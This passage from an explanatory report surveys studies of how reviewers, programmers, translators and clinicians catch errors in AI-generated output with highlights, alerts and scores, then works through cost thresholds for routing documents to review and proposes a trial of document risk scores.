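Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several explanations for why lower trust didn't lead to more editing. Learning a complicated interface may have distracted participants from the draft. Participants may also have distrusted the language model but trusted PaperTrail to warn them about problems. Or the interface may have raised trust for some people and lowered it for others, hiding any effect on the average. More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit, and new questions took about 90 seconds to answer. One wrote that the lack of time had made them rely more on the AI.

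Another possible explanation is that PaperTrail marked claims in the chatbot's answers, not in the draft that participants were editing. To correct the draft, participants had to ask a relevant question, notice a problem in the answer and then find the same problem in the draft.

Reliance is also a poor measure of what reviewers catch, because leaving a true sentence alone counts as reliance and deleting it counts as independence. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't grade the edited texts, so participants could have corrected more errors with PaperTrail without changing more words. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a change in reliance of 0.1. The researchers excluded another 12 people who finished the tasks, for reasons such as rushing, entering gibberish or being unable to use the slow system properly, and some of them may have been the most reliant.

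### Highlights for programmers and translators

Highlights in the text itself can change what people edit. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers three short tasks with flawed code from OpenAI's Codex, a model that is now very old. Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on tokens to which Codex had assigned a low probability, and once with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. The researchers predicted those edits from the changes six other programmers had made to the same code.

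| Average | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Tests that the final code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when improbable tokens were. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the effect on speed, since 70% of programmers ran out of time without highlights, compared with 44% when likely edits were highlighted.

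Highlighting likely edits affected programmers' editing much more than highlighting improbable tokens did. Programmers changed or removed 65% of the tokens highlighted as likely edits, compared with 47% of the same tokens when they had no highlights. For improbable tokens, the figures were 26% and 23%. A model may assign a token a low probability because a variable could have many good names, so these highlights often marked correct code.

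This was close to a best case, because the software had examples of how people had already fixed the same code. The software also couldn't mark omissions. In one task, the code needed an extra step for a special case that the tests didn't cover, and three of the nine programmers who saw highlights on likely edits missed it.

The dislike of whole-response scores mentioned earlier comes from interviews after these tasks, where the programmers saw a mock-up with a single score for all the code. One said they would throw away low-scoring code and write it themselves. That might be sensible for a short function but not for a long report. Nobody used the single score in a task, so the interviews don't show how it would affect which errors programmers catch.

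Professional translators disliked highlights even though the highlights seemed to help. In the main experiment in *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without highlights. Others saw highlights based on a trained error detector, the translation model's own uncertainty, or where at least two of three other professionals had made edits.

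The researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed meanings and altered numbers. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them than those without, though this estimate is rough because each design had only six translators. Most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

Highlights also changed how much some translators edited. For passages that the other professionals had edited, Italian translators changed 37% of the text when it was highlighted and 18% when it wasn't. For Dutch, the figures were 26% and 28%. Edit counts include both useful corrections and unnecessary changes, so the larger difference in Italian doesn't show that highlights worked better there. The planted errors are better evidence because they clearly needed correcting.

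### Coloured alerts on clinical notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied alerts during real visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians wrote the notes, and software called AI Consult checked them using the language model GPT-4o. It gave each part of a visit a colour. Green meant no concern, yellow produced an optional warning, and red opened a message that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. Yellow and red alerts came with a reason and a suggested action.

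Penda randomly gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians. The comparison covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The share of patients who later said they weren't feeling better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

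The alerts alone did little at first. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert still in place, including visits with clinicians who didn't have the tool, for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts, although Penda's staff judged most of the alerts to be good.

Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The rate of unresolved red alerts fell substantially, and the tool's effect on clinical errors grew after the first month. The study can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the coaching, since only clinicians with the tool received this feedback. Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its thresholds during the first month.

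The published reductions imply that clinicians in these clinics who worked without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. An alert system for documents that rarely contain errors would have far fewer chances to help. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, although the raters were blinded, which limits the risk of bias.

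### Statcheck in peer review

Statcheck is a program that looks for inconsistent statistics in research papers by recalculating each p-value from the other numbers reported with it. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. For example, a paper might report a t-statistic of 1.95 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.04. The correct two-sided value is 0.06, on the other side of the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance.

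*Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two psychology journals that adopted statcheck with two similar journals that didn't, using more than 7,000 articles from before and after the change. Inconsistent p-values fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck, as did the more serious errors that affect whether a result counts as significant.

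The journals chose to adopt the program, so other changes in their editorial policies might explain part of the decline. The result also covers only the kind of error statcheck can find. Still, it concerns errors in published articles rather than opinions or clicks.

Statcheck's flags are easier to act on than a low claim score because the program gives the recalculated value, so an author can often resolve a flag quickly. Journals can also require a response. PsychOpen, a publisher of psychology journals, has run statcheck on all accepted research articles since the start of 2017 and asks authors to correct every inconsistency before publication.

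### Which studies tested a score

| Study | What reviewers saw | What it described | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | The draft alone | Nothing | None |
| Dratsch and colleagues | A suggested rating | One image | Right and wrong suggestions |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Matched claims and a coverage bar | Claims and answers | Source citations |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Highlights | Tokens | No highlights |
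| Sarti and colleagues | Highlights | Words | No highlights |
| Korom and colleagues | A colour, a reason and an action | Parts of a clinical visit | Clinicians without the tool |
| Nuijten and Wicherts | Inconsistent p-values | Individual statistics | Journals without statcheck |

None of these studies gave reviewers an estimated probability that a whole document contained an error. Penda's colours come closest, but each colour applied to one part of a visit and came with advice. Two of the studies used highlights based on scores for individual words or tokens. The study by Biro and colleagues shows only how reviewers behave without a score.

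### When a document is worth reviewing

When an organisation uses a document score to route documents to reviewers, a review is worth its cost if:

Probability of a serious error × cost of the error × chance that review catches it > cost of review

If a review costs 100, a serious error costs 2,000 and reviewers catch 60% of such errors, the threshold for review is a serious-error probability of 100 / (2,000 × 0.6), or about 8%. The organisation should review documents above this threshold and release the rest.

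The threshold depends heavily on the catch rate. If reviewers caught only a third of serious errors, as the doctors did with faulty drafts, the threshold would rise to 15%. If they caught only 5%, a review would not be worth its cost even for a document certain to contain a serious error.

Dependence between claims can change whether a document is worth reviewing. The 40-claim report described earlier has an 18% chance of a serious error if its claims are independent. If errors share a cause and have a correlation of 0.1, the chance is about 13%. Both figures justify a review if reviewers catch 60% of serious errors, but only the 18% figure does if they catch a third. This assumes that a document with several serious errors does no more harm than a document with one.

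A score is useful only if it changes which documents the organisation reviews. Suppose half of the documents have a 3% chance of a serious error and the other half have a 33% chance. If reviewers catch 60% of these errors, reviewing everything saves an average of 116 per document after the cost of review. Reviewing only the riskier half saves 148, averaged over all the documents. If every document had an 18% chance, the score would add nothing, however well calibrated it was.

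Calibration matters most for documents that are on the wrong side of the threshold. Releasing a document because its score was 5% loses 20 on average if its true risk is 10%, but the average loss is 296 for a document released with a score of 3% and a true risk of 33%.

Review time includes repairing a document as well as reading it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of this problem using 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. Reviewers can also damage a correct document by changing something true. If such changes cause an average loss of 50 per document without a serious error, the threshold in the example rises from 8% to 12%.

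An organisation should also review a small random sample of the documents that fall below the threshold. Otherwise it would never learn how many serious errors the score had missed, and the estimated probabilities could become badly wrong without anyone noticing.

### A fixed budget of claims

The best choice of what to check changes if a reviewer can check a fixed number of claims rather than whole documents. Report A, the earlier example, has 40 independent claims, each with a 2% chance of being false. Report B has one claim with a 40% chance of being false and 39 with a 0.1% chance. Report A is more likely to contain at least one error (55% compared with 42%), so ranking the documents by that probability would put it first.

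Suppose all errors are equally serious and checking a wrong claim catches the error 60% of the time. Checking the doubtful claim in report B then catches 0.24 errors on average, as many as 20 checks in report A.

| How the reviewer uses 40 checks | Expected errors caught |
|---|---|
| All 40 claims in report A | 0.48 |
| All 40 claims in report B | 0.26 |
| The doubtful claim in report B and 39 claims in report A | 0.71 |

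The reviewer should rank claims across all the documents by the expected loss that a check would prevent. If some claims take longer to check than others, the reviewer should divide each claim's expected loss by the time needed to check it.

The ranking should change as the reviewer works. If errors in a report share a cause, a reviewer who finds one false claim should move some of the remaining checks to that report.

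This approach works less well when a single error spoils the whole document. Checking half of report A lowers its probability of containing at least one error from 55% to 43%, and checking the other half lowers it to 27%. Because the second half of the checking reduces the probability more than the first, it can be better to finish checking one document than to check a few claims in each of several.

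### False alarms and rare errors

The decision rule uses a fixed catch rate, but false alarms can lower it. In the study of programmers, highlighting improbable tokens hardly changed which tokens people edited. One programmer remembered a highlight on every second or third line and "completely ignored it". Some translators stopped relying on the highlights because they had noticed errors the software missed. They went back to checking every sentence, which takes longer but may be safer than trusting incomplete highlights.

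While testing AI Consult, Penda found that the software gave too many red alerts for missing details in patients' medical histories. The alerts weren't unreasonable, but following all of them would have required clinicians to change their working habits too much. Penda made the threshold for these alerts more lenient and kept red alerts for missing vital signs such as blood pressure. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at some point still started at 45%, but it fell to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid the problems that triggered alerts.

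False alarms can also cause new errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which mistaken alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. An automatic warning about a correct claim could similarly lead an editor to replace it with a false one.

A lower alert threshold can therefore reduce the number of errors that reviewers catch. Here is an invented example for a set of documents.

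| Threshold | Documents flagged | Serious errors in flagged documents | Catch rate | Share of all serious errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Loose | 40% | 80% | 35% | 28% |

The loose threshold sends four times as many documents to reviewers but catches slightly fewer errors, because reviewers give less attention to each alert. An organisation can test for this by slipping documents with known errors into the queue and measuring the share of those errors that reviewers catch at different thresholds.

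These studies provide little evidence about how closely reviewers check when real errors are rare. Errors affected 22% of the drafts that doctors reviewed, 30% of the later suggestions to radiologists and all of the code that programmers edited. Reviewers who see one serious error in a hundred documents may become less watchful and catch a smaller share of errors than reviewers did in these experiments.

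### A trial of document scores

A useful trial would give professional reviewers a large set of AI-written documents and too little time to check them all carefully. A score could help in two ways, by directing time to the riskier documents and by making reviewers more alert when they read them. A trial with one document at a time and no time limit could not measure the first effect.

The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to one of four groups:

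- The first group gets the documents in random order without scores.
- The second gets them sorted by length, longest first, without scores.
- The third gets them sorted by a real document score and sees the scores.
- The fourth gets the same scores randomly reassigned to other documents, and sorted in the same way.

The second group is necessary because longer documents usually contain more errors, so a score that did no better than a word count would not be worth computing. The fourth group would show whether reviewers respond to the information in the score or just to having a number. Because that group's scores would be misleading, the trial should use copies of documents that nobody will act on.

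The main outcome should be the total harm from serious errors that remain in all the documents, including documents that reviewers never opened. Researchers should also count true statements that reviewers made false. They would need a reference list of errors compiled by several independent experts who had more time than the reviewers and didn't see the scores. Planted errors could supplement this list but shouldn't replace it, because they may be easier or harder to find than a model's natural mistakes.

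Records of the time spent on each document would help explain the result. If reviewers with scores spent more time on low-scoring documents but caught no more errors, they would need better evidence or training. If they divided their time as the group without scores did, they probably ignored the scores. The researchers should separately compare how many errors each group missed in high-scoring documents, since false reassurance would lead reviewers to miss errors there.

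Such a trial would have to be much larger than most of the experiments described here. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 33% to 43%, it would need about 370 reviews of faulty documents per group. Biro and colleagues had 80 in total. If one document in ten is faulty, a reviewer who handles 100 documents would see ten faulty ones. If results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.05, each group would then need about 53 reviewers and 5,300 reviews of all documents, faulty or not.

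Researchers could reduce these numbers by making half of the documents faulty, but reviewers would soon learn to expect errors. A better way to save money would be to start with only the first and third groups, at a realistic error rate, and add the others if the score appears to help.
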